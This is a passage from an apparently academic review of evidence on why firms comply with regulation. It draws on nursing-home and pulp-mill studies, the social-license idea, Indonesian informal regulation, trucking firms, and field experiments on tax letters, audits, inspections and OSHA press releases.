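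Yan and colleagues recorded most motives as present or absent, and looked for the combinations that went with obeying or breaking each rule. One combination went with compliance when present and with violation when absent: seeing the law as a moral authority, believing that other farmers complied, and expecting compliance to bring more benefits than costs. Fear of sanctions did not follow this pattern, in which fear would have helped explain why some farmers complied and a lack of fear would have helped explain why others did not.

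This matters for surveys like the one of nursing homes, because an ordinary regression gives each motive a single coefficient. It assumes that more fear increases compliance by as much as less fear reduces it. If sanctions affect compliance and violation differently, that coefficient could be small even though sanctions matter a lot to some people. A sample of 101 farmers from one province can't show how common such differences are.

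### Fair treatment and legitimacy

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* that legitimacy depends less on whether people win or lose than on how the authorities treat them, which he called procedural justice. *Examining Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Corporate Offending and Beyond-Compliance Behavior* (2018), by Rorie, Simpson and colleagues, lists the six things that people judge in his theory: whether they had a say, and whether the authority was consistent, impartial, accurate, open to correction and respectful. The supporting evidence comes mostly from studies of individuals, such as residents of Chicago and drunk drivers in Australia.

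Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, tested the theory on organizations by returning to the Australian nursing homes. Inspectors had visited 341 of them twice, mostly 18 to 20 months apart. Directors still in their posts answered questions about how fairly the inspectors had treated them, and Makkai and Braithwaite checked whether homes with more satisfied directors had improved more between the visits. Their main analysis covered 192 homes.

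Directors who felt fairly treated thought much better of the regulatory system (correlation 0.54), but their homes did not improve significantly more. Each extra point on the ten-point fairness scale was associated with a gain of 0.15 points in the inspectors' ratings (standard error 0.20). Expected penalties again did not explain the improvement.

The director's sense of having some control over the process was the only element of fairness that predicted improvement. This could be because some directors talked inspectors into higher ratings, which would lead them to report more control and also raise their scores. Makkai and Braithwaite reply that independent raters agreed too closely for persuasion to have had much effect.

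Praise had a clearer effect. Inspectors reported how often they encouraged homes, for example by giving credit for good work. A one-standard-deviation increase in praise was associated with about 1.5 more points out of 31, more than twice the apparent effect of state detection in the earlier study.

The result for fairness may be weak partly because about 84 percent of these directors agreed that inspectors had shown no personal bias against them, which leaves little variation to study. Makkai and Braithwaite suggest that fairness could matter more where regulators are less popular. They also quote the head of an American nursing-home association, who said that an administrator who resented a fine would pay for it by cutting spending on food or medical supplies. Such resentment may be one reason coercion can backfire, as Winter and May found among farmers.

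### What managers say they would do

Rorie and colleagues used a vignette survey, in which respondents read short invented stories and say how likely they would be to act the same way. Researchers vary the details at random, so differences in the answers can't come from differences between the firms. Perceptions of fair procedure and legitimacy predicted managers' answers only where managers dealt directly with regulators, and in a large company, most of the people who affect compliance may never meet an inspector.

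Vignettes and similar surveys support deterrence more than the nursing-home studies did. Rorie and colleagues cite two vignette studies, Paternoster and Simpson (1996) and Simpson and others (2013), among those that found that regulatory activity reduces environmental offending. *Environmental Management Responses to Punishment* gave hypothetical choices to managers at American businesses covered by the Clean Water Act and found that they responded equally to a higher fine and to a greater chance of one, as the risk-neutral firm in the penalty model does. Past penalties against their own facility and its staff's attitudes towards the environment also mattered.

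These results may be compatible with the finding that expected penalties did not predict compliance in the nursing homes. Managers learn the risk from the vignette, but they seldom look it up in ordinary life, and most of the American managers in Thornton and colleagues' survey badly underestimated the fines. Managers may well respond to penalties they are told about and still run their plants with little idea of what the penalties are.

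Stated intentions are weak evidence because people can say they would comply without spending any money. Thornton and colleagues cite Flannery and May's (2000) study of environmental managers in metal finishing, in which financial cost had no effect on intended decisions when the consequences for human health were serious. Managers might decide differently if they had to pay for compliance from a real budget.

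### What survives inspectors' ratings

The nursing home directors' ratings of their own compliance had a correlation of 0.88 with inspectors' ratings. This is only limited reassurance that self-reports are accurate, because interviewers had given the directors a copy of the official ratings and asked where they disagreed. Managers without such a copy have much more freedom to overstate their compliance.

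Comparing inspectors' ratings with directors' own ratings supports normative motives more than one might expect. Braithwaite and Makkai report that directors who believed in the standards ran nursing homes that inspectors rated somewhat higher, although belief did not predict the directors' own ratings of their homes. If directors were flattering themselves, belief would tend to predict their own ratings and not the inspectors'. However, the interviews took place after the inspections, so a good result may have made the standards seem more sensible to directors.

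Belief in the standards, praise, a sense of control and the perceived chance of state detection were all somewhat related to the compliance inspectors observed, but the size of the expected penalty and the overall fairness of the process were not. None of the motives in the 1991 study mattered nearly as much as which state a home was in. Homes in the other three states scored far higher than those in South Australia, with standardized coefficients of around 0.4, against 0.14 at most for perceived detection. Differences between inspectors may explain some of that gap, since Braithwaite and Makkai had tested their consistency only within two states. These results only partly support Winter and May's finding. Conscience may well count for as much as calculation, but neither explained much of the variation in compliance among these homes.

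Nearly all of this evidence concerns small organizations, but excess compliance is most plausible at large, conspicuous plants. The interviews at pulp mills, where managers spoke of pressure from the public, are a partial exception. The director of a 40-person nursing home can give an order and see whether staff carry it out, but the executive who answers a questionnaire for a large company may know little about the decisions that lead to a violation. Size also seems to change how firms respond to enforcement. In Thornton and colleagues' survey, the odds that a company had acted on news of a penalty elsewhere were about 3.5 times as high for companies with at least 100 employees as for smaller ones.

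## Comparing similar plants: community pressure and the social license

The American paper mills that Shimshack and Ward studied discharged far less than their permits allowed, and fear of a fine explained only part of the gap. Interviews at similar mills suggest other reasons. *Explaining Corporate Environmental Performance* (Kagan, Gunningham and Thornton, 2003) compared 14 pulp and paper mills: four in British Columbia, four in Washington state, three in Georgia, two in New Zealand and one in Australia. The researchers chose mills with the same basic production technology, so that differences in pollution would mostly reflect how firms ran them.

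Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton (2002) point out in *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* that pulp makers compete fiercely, make profits only intermittently, and can rarely charge more for a cleaner product, which makes the industry a hard test for public pressure. It is an easy test in another respect, because pulp mills smell, give off plumes of steam, and had been the target of a worldwide Greenpeace campaign against dioxins, the toxic and long-lasting compounds that can form when a mill bleaches pulp with chlorine.

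### Fourteen mills

The researchers carried out about 70 interviews. They spoke to the environmental manager at every mill, usually to the mill manager, and often to head-office staff, regulators and local activists. They asked what managers were proudest of and what they had left undone, and pressed for detailed stories about particular problems.

From the answers they placed each mill on a scale of "management style". Environmental Laggards comply only to avoid costly enforcement. Reluctant Compliers try to meet the minimum but take short cuts unless someone is watching. Committed Compliers aim to obey consistently, Environmental Strategists do more than the law asks because they expect it to pay in the long run, and True Believers also call it the right thing to do. The researchers settled these ratings before they analysed the mills' pollution figures, so that the figures would not colour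 their judgement. (The precaution wasn't watertight, because they had picked three of the mills for their excellent reputation and two for an average or poor one.)

They then compared the ratings with the mills' discharges in 1998 and 1999. They had figures for 12 mills on oxygen demand and suspended solids, and for nine mills on chlorinated organic compounds, a rough indicator of dioxins.

All the mills generally kept within their permits. At the nine American and Canadian mills where the researchers could compare discharges with permit limits, discharges averaged 38 percent of the limit for oxygen demand and 36 percent for suspended solids, close to what Shimshack and Ward found. Between 1990 and 1999, British Columbia's 22 pulp mills cut oxygen demand per ton of pulp by 91 percent and chlorinated compounds by 83 percent, and the gap between the best and worst mills narrowed.

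Kagan and colleagues attribute most of this to the law. The largest reductions came from expensive equipment, such as wastewater treatment plants, which firms installed because a rule required it or soon would. With a rule in place, each firm knew that its competitors would also have to spend the money.

Legal differences explained much less about which mills were cleanest. Average oxygen demand and chlorinated discharges did not differ significantly between jurisdictions, and mills within a single state differed as much as mills in different countries. The penalty model, by contrast, predicts that American mills would pollute less, because American regulators punish more often and more heavily than those in the other three countries.

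The researchers themselves point out a flaw in this comparison. American rules required mills to install secondary wastewater treatment in the 1970s, but Canadian mills on the coast did not have to until the 1990s. By 1998 the Canadian mills therefore had newer and better equipment, and they appeared cleaner even though their regulator had acted later. The study also covered so few mills that it could easily have missed a moderate effect of enforcement.

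Management style was more closely related to pollution. True Believers' mills discharged an average of 1,288 kilograms of oxygen demand a day, Environmental Strategists' 2,304, Committed Compliers' 3,607, and the one clear Reluctant Complier's 4,726. There were no Laggards. The correlation between style and oxygen demand was 0.76. At the seven American mills, True Believers reported no chemical spills in either year, while Committed Compliers averaged 3.5 a year. Preventing spills depends more on care and training than on costly equipment, and True Believers seem unlikely to have hidden theirs.

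The steady progression in the averages is based on very few mills, however. The lowest average comes from a single mill, and it is an estimate because the researchers adjusted for the mill's partial use of a dirtier pulping process. One Committed Complier in British Columbia had the second-lowest oxygen demand of any mill. It had a new treatment plant, stood in view of a busy highway, and had been the site of dramatic demonstrations.

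Money also mattered. Mills whose parent companies had earned more in the early 1990s discharged less at the end of the decade, although profits in 1998 and 1999 made no visible difference. Fourteen mills were too few for a regression to separate the effect of management style from those of money and equipment. Still, two of the True Believers had good or excellent records despite struggling financially throughout the 1990s, which is hard to explain by spare cash.

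### Two mills in Washington

The best evidence for community pressure comes from two mills that the researchers call TS and JF. Both were in Washington, under the same laws and agencies. JF belonged to a larger company with healthy profits, yet its oxygen demand was more than three times that of TS, even after adjustment for its dirtier process.

TS stood on the waterfront of a fairly large city, in sight of downtown offices, and several environmental groups watched it closely. Its environmental manager met most of them two or three times a month, and the company invited activists to its permit negotiations. When a pipe carrying treated waste burst and white foam spread across the bay, TS shut the mill, put a boom around the foam, and called the regulators and then the activists. JF was the main employer in a small town miles from the nearest city. Some owners of expensive holiday homes complained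 about its plumes, but its managers felt much less exposed than TS's managers did and mentioned no voluntary measures to win trust.

Openness brought TS some practical benefits. When the state required both mills to plan how they would control dioxins, it gave TS 18 months to submit one engineering report, but gave JF ten months to submit three documents, two of which needed official approval. Environmental groups also sided with TS in a dispute with the government over cleaning up a contaminated site, and the company's manager said the resulting settlement saved millions of dollars.

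Location alone can't explain the differences between mills. TS bought its mill in the early 1980s from a company notorious for neglecting the local environment, and the mill became receptive to activists only after a change in management. In New Zealand, a mill that Greenpeace targeted went to court to restrain individual members and ran its own media campaign. "Our PR guy enjoyed the scrap," its environmental manager recalled. That mill's wastewater had the highest oxygen demand and suspended solids in the sample.

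### Three licenses

Many managers said they needed more than a government permit to stay in business, and Gunningham and colleagues built their explanation on this idea. A mill's regulatory license consists of its permits and other legal duties. Its economic license consists of the returns investors and lenders expect and what customers are willing to buy. Its social license consists of the demands that communities, activists and the public make, whether or not they are legal requirements. Only the regulatory license is written down, so managers have to guess at much of the rest.

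A mill's neighbours often enforce its social license through its legal one. When they dislike a smell, they complain to the regulator. One Australian mill had been in court three or four times, always over odour, and the regulator seemed to prosecute only when enough people had complained. Residents can also press politicians for stricter limits or object when a mill needs a new permit. After New Zealand gave individuals the right to challenge permits, one mill faced 169 submissions, and 32 people spoke at its public hearings. A mill that ignored its neighbours risked waiting years for permission to change its equipment.

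Legal violations give activists and investors a reason to distrust a mill's managers. Bad publicity can then reduce sales, share prices and access to capital. This reputational penalty may be many times larger than the fine.

The history of one mill in British Columbia, which the researchers call SH, involves all three licenses. In November 1988, scientists found dioxins in shellfish near the mill. Activists demonstrated against SH and its parent company, which announced it would rebuild the mill for about a billion Canadian dollars. In 1989 the province tightened its pollution limits and raised fines, and in 1991 it ordered pulp mills to eliminate chlorinated discharges by the end of 2002. Greenpeace then organised a German boycott of chlorine-bleached paper, and some of SH's customers asked for chlorine-free pulp.

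Public pressure pushed SH far beyond its legal duties, and it became the first company in North America to complete a full-scale trial of one type of entirely chlorine-free pulp. But the paper was cream-coloured and expensive, and too few customers wanted it. Losses forced the mill to go back to using some chlorine, and the company replaced its managing director. SH was still among the cleanest mills in the sample in the late 1990s, but managers elsewhere regarded it as an example of what not to do.

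Managers often described protecting their social license as a business calculation. One corporate official called environmental care "risk management", because the company could not afford to have its operations closed down. Another mill in British Columbia spent $13 million on odour control that no law required, which its managers said was "to pacify the community". Complaints fell from more than 300 a year to about 50. True Believers also talked about principle, but they thought a good reputation was essential to business success too. Since social and business motives could both lead to the same spending, the interviews can't show which one decided it.

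### Plants without a regulator

Kagan and colleagues could not quantify the public pressure each mill faced, so this part of their case depends on managers' accounts and a few well-chosen comparisons. Pargal and Wheeler (1996), in *Informal Regulation of Industrial Pollution in Developing Countries*, tested the effect of such pressure statistically, using data on water pollution from Indonesian factories in 1989 and 1990. The country did not yet have nationwide environmental regulation, so any restraint the factories showed can't have come from fear of national inspectors.

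Pargal and Wheeler treat pollution as something a factory buys, like labour or energy, with the surrounding community as the seller. The price is what the factory expects its pollution to cost it. Where neighbours can make more trouble, the price is higher and the factory should pollute less. They related each factory's oxygen demand to this price, allowing for the cost of labour, energy and materials and for factory features such as size.

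Factories in poorer and less educated communities polluted much more intensively than factories in richer and better educated ones. Poorer people may value income more relative to clean water, but Pargal and Wheeler thought the difference was too large for this to be the only reason. They suggested that richer communities are also better at putting pressure on factories. If so, informal enforcement gives the least protection to people who can't organise. Dirty factories may also choose poor districts because land is cheap there, which might explain part of the pattern.

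Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Formal and Informal Regulation of Industrial Pollution* (Pargal and colleagues, 1997) reported significant informal regulation in Indonesia and the United States, where it extended to pollutants that the law already controlled. But *Inspections and emissions in India* (Pargal, Mani and Huq) found little sign that community pressure or official inspections had done much to reduce emissions from Indian plants.

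Indonesia's pollution agency later tried to strengthen public pressure through a programme called PROPER, which published a colour rating for each factory. Gold and green went to the best performers, blue to factories that met the standards, and red and black to those that did not. Neighbours could see that their local factory was rated black without having to understand a discharge report. According to *What Is PROPER?*, the agency developed the scheme with a World Bank team and began with 187 factories, rating only their water pollution because it already had that data.

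Gunningham and colleagues describe PROPER as reportedly very successful, but the effect of publicity is difficult to isolate. The data came partly from an earlier programme, PROKASIH, under which regulators asked factories to clean up their discharges into rivers. Afsah, Laplante and Makarim (1996), in *Program-Based Pollution Control Management*, found that participating factories had made efforts to control emissions even though monitoring and enforcement were weak. Some rated factories may therefore have been improving already. A manager whose factory is rated black also learns that the regulator knows about the factory and may come back. But in British Columbia, which published a similar list of polluters, mill managers said they feared the public more than the agency.

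### Why truckers did less

The same three researchers later looked for an industry in which public pressure would be weak. In *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (2009), Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham studied 16 small and medium-sized American trucking companies, eight in California and eight in Texas, with fleets of 4 to 363 trucks. California's air regulator estimated that diesel exhaust caused 4,500 deaths a year in the state. Federal law required manufacturers to build cleaner engines but did not require anyone to replace old ones. A new truck could cost $150,000, and fitting pollution controls to an old one cost $10,000 to $25,000.

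The researchers interviewed company officials in 2006 and estimated each fleet's emissions from its fuel, the age of its engines, its maintenance, and how fast, how far and how long its trucks drove or idled. Emissions varied more than twentyfold. State rules explained some of the variation, but the main influence was what was profitable in each company's part of the market. Diesel was expensive, for example, so some companies limited their trucks' speed to save fuel, which also reduced pollution. Public pressure had little or no effect.

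Even companies with clean engines were not necessarily trying to limit pollution. The company with the worst overall ranking owned only trucks from 2003 or later, but it ran them at 70 miles an hour and let them idle for long periods.

Thornton and colleagues note that Wal-Mart, UPS and FedEx had all taken considerable steps that no law required, such as UPS's purchase of 50 hybrid delivery trucks. A small haulier has no well-known name to protect, and someone who breathes its exhaust beside a highway is unlikely to know whose truck it was.

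Public pressure also did not lead to stricter rules for trucks, although it had for pulp mills. Banning old engines would have bankrupted thousands of small firms spread across nearly every congressional district, and neither the EPA nor environmental groups tried to persuade Congress to do it. According to FleetOwner's *Are emissions-reducing strategies working?* (2008), a trade-press account of the researchers' earlier work, trucking associations were lobbying against California's plan to phase out old engines. California adopted the plan anyway in December 2008, but most small truckers did not have to replace or refit anything until 2013.

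The contrast suggests that public pressure works best on a firm that people can see and identify. It helps if the firm can't move, because it must live with its neighbours and keep applying for permits. Someone also has to organise the complaints, and the firm needs enough money to act on them. We can't tell how much each condition matters, because mills and truckers differ in all of them, as well as in size and in how strictly they are regulated. Two True Believers in the pulp study were struggling financially, which casts some doubt on the need for money, although no trucker could have bought new engines without it, however willing.

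Community pressure also depends on people noticing the harm and caring about it. Residents made odour a priority at many mills, although most regulators considered its environmental effects minor. Dioxin has no smell, and Gunningham and colleagues think its discovery in mill waste would have gone almost unnoticed if the public had not already heard that it was dangerous. It was also found in nappies, coffee filters and tampons, so customers had reason to worry about their own health. The mill with the lowest chlorinated discharges in the sample made nappies and had acted because European customers were concerned. Boycotts are harder to organise when a product is safe to use and its manufacture harms only people far away.

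### A license that nobody issues

The term "social license" emerged in the American pulp and paper industry in 1996, according to *Environmental Groups Treading the Discursive Tightrope of Social License* (McGaurr and Lester, 2017). Oil, mining and forestry companies soon took it up. Critics object that the term is so vague that almost anyone can claim to have a social license. McGaurr and Lester cite research on how mining and energy companies can use the term to sideline opponents and argue against further regulation. A company can claim the community's consent after talking only to people who agree with it.

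Campaigners also use the term "social license" freely to demand stricter rules, and some company officials complain that this has spoiled it. In 2013 an Australian senator said that an environmental group opposing an iron ore mine lacked a social license.

The vagueness also makes the idea hard for researchers to test. If they infer from a clean mill that its social license was demanding, and from a dirty one that its license was lax or that the mill misread it, the idea fits every possible result, much like Becker's portmanteau variable. Kagan and colleagues partly avoid this by describing each mill's surroundings separately from its pollution, but they had no measure of pressure that could have proved them wrong. The idea is easier to test when researchers specify who can hurt the firm and how, as with the New Zealand residents who could delay a mill's permit for years.

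## Field experiments: tax letters, audits, inspections and publicity

Managers at the pulp mills said that their neighbours worried them, but nobody could test whether the mills would have polluted more without those neighbours. Field experiments come closer to such a test because they randomly select which firms a tax office or regulator threatens, inspects or appeals to. An appeal to conscience does not change the expected penalty, and an audit threat contains no moral argument, so trials of the two can in principle separate motives that surveys do not.

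### Income that someone else reports

The most informative tax experiment involved individuals, not companies. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues studied more than 40,000 Danish income-tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

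Auditors found almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported to the tax authority, but a good deal on income that only the taxpayer reported, such as the profits of the self-employed. Since third parties report most Danish income, evasion was modest overall. People who had been audited or had received a threatening letter later declared more self-reported income, but neither treatment changed how much third-party-reported income they declared.

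The penalty model can explain this pattern if one uses the right chance of detection. With a 30 percent tax and a 2 percent chance of an audit, the penalty in Allingham and Sandmo's version must be $15 per hidden dollar to deter evasion. For wages, however, the chance of detection is much higher than the audit rate, because the tax office can check the return against the employer's report by computer. If that check catches 95 percent of false returns, a penalty of just under 32 cents per hidden dollar is enough, which is less than two cents more than the unpaid tax. An economist who used the audit rate would wrongly attribute wage earners' compliance to conscience (often called tax morale) rather than to the high chance of being caught.

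This doesn't rule out conscience. Some people with self-reported income declared it honestly, though fewer than the audits suggested, because auditors can't find everything. People who want to cheat may also prefer to be self-employed, which would exaggerate the difference in evasion between the two kinds of income. The letter experiment avoids this problem because recipients were chosen at random, and its results support the same conclusion.

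A company's sales to other companies leave invoices in the customers' books, but its cash sales to passers-by may leave no record. The company's honesty therefore probably varies from one line of its accounts to the next, and a single compliance rate for the whole company would hide that.

### Two letters to Israeli corporations

Ariel (2012), in *Deterrence and Moral Persuasion Effects on Corporate Tax Compliance*, ran an experiment with 4,395 corporations in Israel. One group received a letter with a deterrent message, a second received a moral appeal, and a third received no letter. Ariel compared how the groups changed on three measures, including reported sales and tax paid. Neither letter produced a statistically significant improvement, and corporations that received the moral appeal claimed more deductions afterwards.

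This result is only weak evidence about what motivates corporations. If only the moral letter had failed, the trial would be evidence that corporations care about audits and not about duty. Since both failed, the problem may be with letters themselves. An outside accountant may prepare the return, and whoever opens the letter may never mention it to the people who decide what to declare. Corporations also vary so much in size that a few large ones can change a group's average by more than any letter would, so a trial can miss a real but moderate effect.

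Moral letters to individuals have sometimes worked better. When Norway's tax office wrote to people who had probably misreported foreign income, a moral letter led them to declare more, but only a letter about the chance of detection had a lasting effect.

### Scarecrows in Uruguay

For *Tax Audits as Scarecrows* (2023), Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million a year in tax. Firms whose letters included information about audits later paid significantly more tax than firms whose letters left it out. Both groups received a letter, so a reminder that the tax authority exists can't explain the difference.

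The experiment also tested how firms weigh the threat. The authority quoted different audit probabilities and penalty rates to similar firms. If firms calculate as Allingham and Sandmo assumed, those that were quoted higher numbers should have paid more, but they didn't. In a separate part of the experiment, the authority warned some firms of a 25 percent chance of an audit and others of a 50 percent chance, but the higher figure made no detectable difference.

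Before any letter came, firms had also tended to overestimate the chance of an audit. Under the penalty model, accurate information should have reassured them and led them to evade more, but they evaded less. Bérgolo and colleagues conclude that reading about audits frightens managers, who then disregard how likely an audit is, much as a scarecrow frightens birds that don't estimate the risk from farmers.

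This helps explain why directors of Australian nursing homes who expected heavier penalties complied no better than others. If managers respond to having punishment on their minds, and hardly at all to its size or likelihood, then multiplying the probabilities and penalties they report in a survey won't predict compliance, even among those who comply out of fear. These firms are still calculating, in the sense that they pay up to avoid trouble, but they calculate badly. It also means that the expected penalty, worked out from official figures, is a poor guide to how much fear enforcement produces, and some apparent excess compliance may come from fear out of proportion to the risk.

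### A visit from a revenue officer

Letters are cheap to send but easy to ignore. *Heard it Through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect of more personal attention on American firms that the Internal Revenue Service thought likely to fall behind with the income and payroll taxes they withhold from employees' wages. Some firms got a visit from a revenue officer, some got a mildly worded letter, and others got neither.

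Among the 12,172 firms in one comparison, about 58 percent of those not contacted paid some tax in the next quarter. Boning and colleagues estimate that a visit raised that share by 12.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.1, so the true effect is very likely between 10.6 and 14.8 points. They estimate that a letter raised it by 3.4 points, with a plausible range of 1.2 to 5.5. The estimated effect of a visit was nearly four times that of a letter.

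They also measured the amount of tax, on a logarithmic scale that gives great weight to the step from paying nothing to paying something. Visits seem to have worked mainly by getting firms that had been paying nothing to start paying, which would account for more than nine-tenths of the effect on this measure if those firms paid about as much as the usual payer.

It is harder to say whether fear explains the response, because an officer at the door can threaten the firm but can also explain what it owes, agree a schedule of payments, or embarrass an owner who has been putting the matter off. These firms were also already in trouble, so their response is little evidence about the many that pay on time without a visit.

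The visits also affected some firms that officers did not visit. Other clients of a visited firm's tax preparer paid slightly more tax, presumably because the preparer passed on the news or became more careful. The visited firm's subsidiaries paid slightly less, perhaps because the group had used its cash to pay the visited firm's bill. Letters had no such effects. In enforcement records, the preparer's other clients would appear to have complied without enforcement, as Shimshack and Ward's paper mills do when the state fines another mill. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers judge both the visits and the letters cost-effective.

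### Random inspections in California and Gujarat

Results are easier to measure in tax trials because the tax office can count what it collects. Outside tax, researchers need another measure. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, used injuries. They compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's workplace-safety regulator had inspected at random with 409 similar workplaces that had been eligible but were not selected. Relative to the others, the inspected workplaces had a 9.4 percent fall in injuries and a 26 percent fall in the cost of injuries, both statistically significant. The inspected firms had no measurable loss of jobs or sales.

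Weil's study of construction had raised the possibility that employers fix whatever inspectors cite and leave the real dangers alone. The Californian result eases that concern in a way compliance figures cannot, because the workplaces became safer. It also suggests that there had been dangers to fix, and so that these employers had not been fully protecting their workers out of conscience or fear of lawsuits.

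More inspections do not always improve compliance much. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 industrial plants, conducted with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. For two years the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of a randomly chosen group of plants, and it had to assign the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly better than the rest.

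When the regulator could choose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and visited the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. It imposed severe sanctions, such as ordering a plant to close, mostly on extreme polluters. A random visit usually found a plant that was somewhat over the limit, which the regulator was unlikely to punish. In the penalty model, the experiment therefore raised p, the chance of detection, for plants where q, the chance of punishment after detection, was close to zero, so the overall chance of punishment, pq, hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

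The two trials therefore disagree less than they seem to. Shimshack and Ward found a similar contrast in a 2005 American study. Inspections that ended in a fine reduced violations across the state, while inspections without one had no detectable effect. Inspectors who cannot act on what they find seem to deter few firms, at least when managers know this.

### Press releases about other people's violations

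OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, and its state counterparts inspected fewer than 1 percent of American workplaces in 2016. In 2009, hoping to get more out of each inspection, OSHA began to publicise the worst results. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the regional office was to send a press release to local newspapers and the industry's trade press. David Michaels, the agency's head, called this "regulation by shaming". In spring 2009, OSHA fined a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, $73,275, and the local paper reported the fine and the plant's missing guardrails the same day.

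In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020), who also worked on the Californian study, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A firm fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, and OSHA had not disclosed the cutoff outside the agency, so managers had no reason to aim for the lower figure. Johnson looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres of a fined firm, and compared those near firms just above the cutoff with those near firms just below it.

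Regional offices followed the rule loosely, so crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection at peers of firms above the line than at peers of firms below it. If the releases caused this difference, the effect of a release must be about four times as large, because only about a quarter of the firms had one because of the cutoff. Johnson estimates that a release led to 1.68 fewer violations per inspection, a 73 percent drop from the average of 2.3.

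That figure has become the study's best-known result, but it is imprecise. The standard error is 0.64, so the plausible range runs from about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and the upper end is more than the average workplace had. A drop of a fifth would also fit the data. The evidence that the effect exists is stronger. Johnson found no effect at false cutoffs set as a check, or among neighbours in other sectors. Before 2009, when only two of OSHA's ten regions used the $40,000 cutoff, the effect appears only in those two. It lasted for the three years that Johnson could follow, and it extended to the violations that inspectors considered most dangerous.

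The effect also extended beyond the immediate neighbourhood. Peers within 10 kilometres had 0.84 fewer violations per inspection (standard error 0.41), and peers within 50 kilometres had 0.66 fewer (standard error 0.25), or about 30 percent.

Johnson's published paper equates one press release with 210 inspections. His 2017 working paper gave the figure as "at least 40" and explained the calculation. Earlier research had estimated that an inspection reduces violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 percent. A release reduced violations at peers by 73 percent, so Johnson reasoned that it achieved two to three times as much at each peer as an inspection there would have. With an average of 20 inspected peers within five kilometres, this makes at least 40 inspections. (On the 48 percent estimate, the ratio is about 1.5 and the total is nearer 30.) The published figure seems to be higher because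 it covers a radius of 50 kilometres, an area a hundred times as large. Johnson (2022) explained in a talk that peers within that radius improved 75 percent as much as if OSHA had inspected every one of them.

Both numbers are only rough comparisons between press releases and inspections. The working paper's calculation includes a release's effect on other firms but counts an inspection's effect only on the firm inspected. A fine with no press release can also alarm other firms, as it did among the paper mills. OSHA also can't replace 210 inspections with a release, because it needs an inspection and a large penalty before it has something to announce.

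### Whose reaction employers feared

A press release might improve compliance just by informing managers that OSHA exists and fines people. Johnson gives several arguments against this explanation. One is that if managers were learning about enforcement, they should have concentrated on the standards named in the release. Inspectors found 0.22 fewer violations of those standards at peers of firms above the cutoff, and also 0.22 fewer violations of all the others. But violations of the named standards were rarer to begin with, so they fell by 25 percent and the rest by 15 percent. That difference is well within the margin of error, but the test can't rule out some learning.

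Johnson also argues that publicised firms could learn nothing about enforcement from a press release, because they had already been inspected and fined. Yet they improved more than firms that had paid nearly the same penalty without publicity. This result is weaker than the one for peers. Among inspections not triggered by an accident or complaint, the improvement was 0.64 violations with a standard error of 0.74, too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

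His best evidence comes from comparing counties by how common unions were. Where they were relatively common, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations per inspection at peers within 10 kilometres (standard error 0.65). Where they were less common, the estimate was almost exactly zero (standard error 0.52). He found nearly the same contrast between states without and with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions by forbidding contracts that require workers to pay union fees. Employers in areas with strong unions responded whether or not their own workers belonged to one.

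Johnson thinks employers feared how their workers would react to the news. A worker who learns that a plant is dangerous can leave, ask for higher pay, or demand that the employer fix the hazard, and the last two are much more likely to succeed with a union nearby. If Johnson is right, employers comply to avoid the reputational penalty of a press release, which is a calculated motive but has little to do with the fine.

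Union strength was not randomly assigned, though. Places with strong unions also differ in their industries, politics and newspapers, any of which might make employers more sensitive to bad press. Workers can also call OSHA, and union members may be more willing to do so. About a third of the inspections in Johnson's data followed a complaint, a referral or a serious accident. An employer who fears that a newspaper story will prompt a call to OSHA is afraid of an ordinary inspection and fines. The evidence can't separate that fear from the fear of strikes and resignations.

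Either way, the workers in danger were also able to retaliate against the company. Workers know where the hazard is, supply labor the company needs, and are in the building every day. If Johnson is right that press releases had no effect where workers had little bargaining power, publicity about harm to third parties (people who are not the firm's customers, investors or staff) should be even less likely to work, unless someone with power over the firm takes up their cause.

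### What a letter can test

In these trials, firms responded to the prospect of detection when it could have consequences, and to publicity when someone could act on it. A moral appeal alone did not improve compliance in the only one of these trials that tested it on companies. These results favour calculated motives over normative ones, and the Danish audits suggest that much apparent honesty in tax depends on whether someone else has reported the income.

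However, the evidence that conscience doesn't motivate firms is weaker than the evidence that the risk of detection does. It comes largely from one Israeli trial in which threats failed too. The two kinds of letter also differ in how much they tell managers, regardless of which motive is stronger. A threat of an audit can be news to a manager who wasn't expecting one, while an appeal to pay one's fair share repeats what the manager has already heard.

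A trial of moral letters measures what one more appeal adds to the norms that people already hold, and those norms are equally strong in the group that gets the letter and the group that doesn't. Suppose that a company's finance director learned as a trainee accountant never to sign a false return and would resign before doing so. She will send in the same return whether or not she gets the letter, so the experiment will record no effect at her company, even though it complies entirely because of her conscience. A director who has never cared about the rules is unlikely to start caring because of a letter from the tax office.

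Norms of this kind form over years, through training, colleagues and the belief that competitors also obey. That belief may itself depend on enforcement, if Bowles was right that most people comply as long as somebody catches the cheats. These trials followed firms for only a few years, which may be too short for the belief to weaken. Testing this would require a government to tell a random set of firms that it had stopped inspecting them, keep its word for a decade, and count their violations some other way, and none of these trials came close to doing that.

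## Share prices: when exposure costs more than the fine

OSHA's press releases seem to have worked because employers feared losing money from bad publicity, but counts of safety violations don't measure how much they stood to lose. Share prices provide a rough estimate. When investors learn that a company has broken the law, and expect customers, lenders or staff to treat it worse as a result, they immediately pay less for its shares. Economists have used such falls since the early 1980s to estimate reputational penalties.

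### How an event study works

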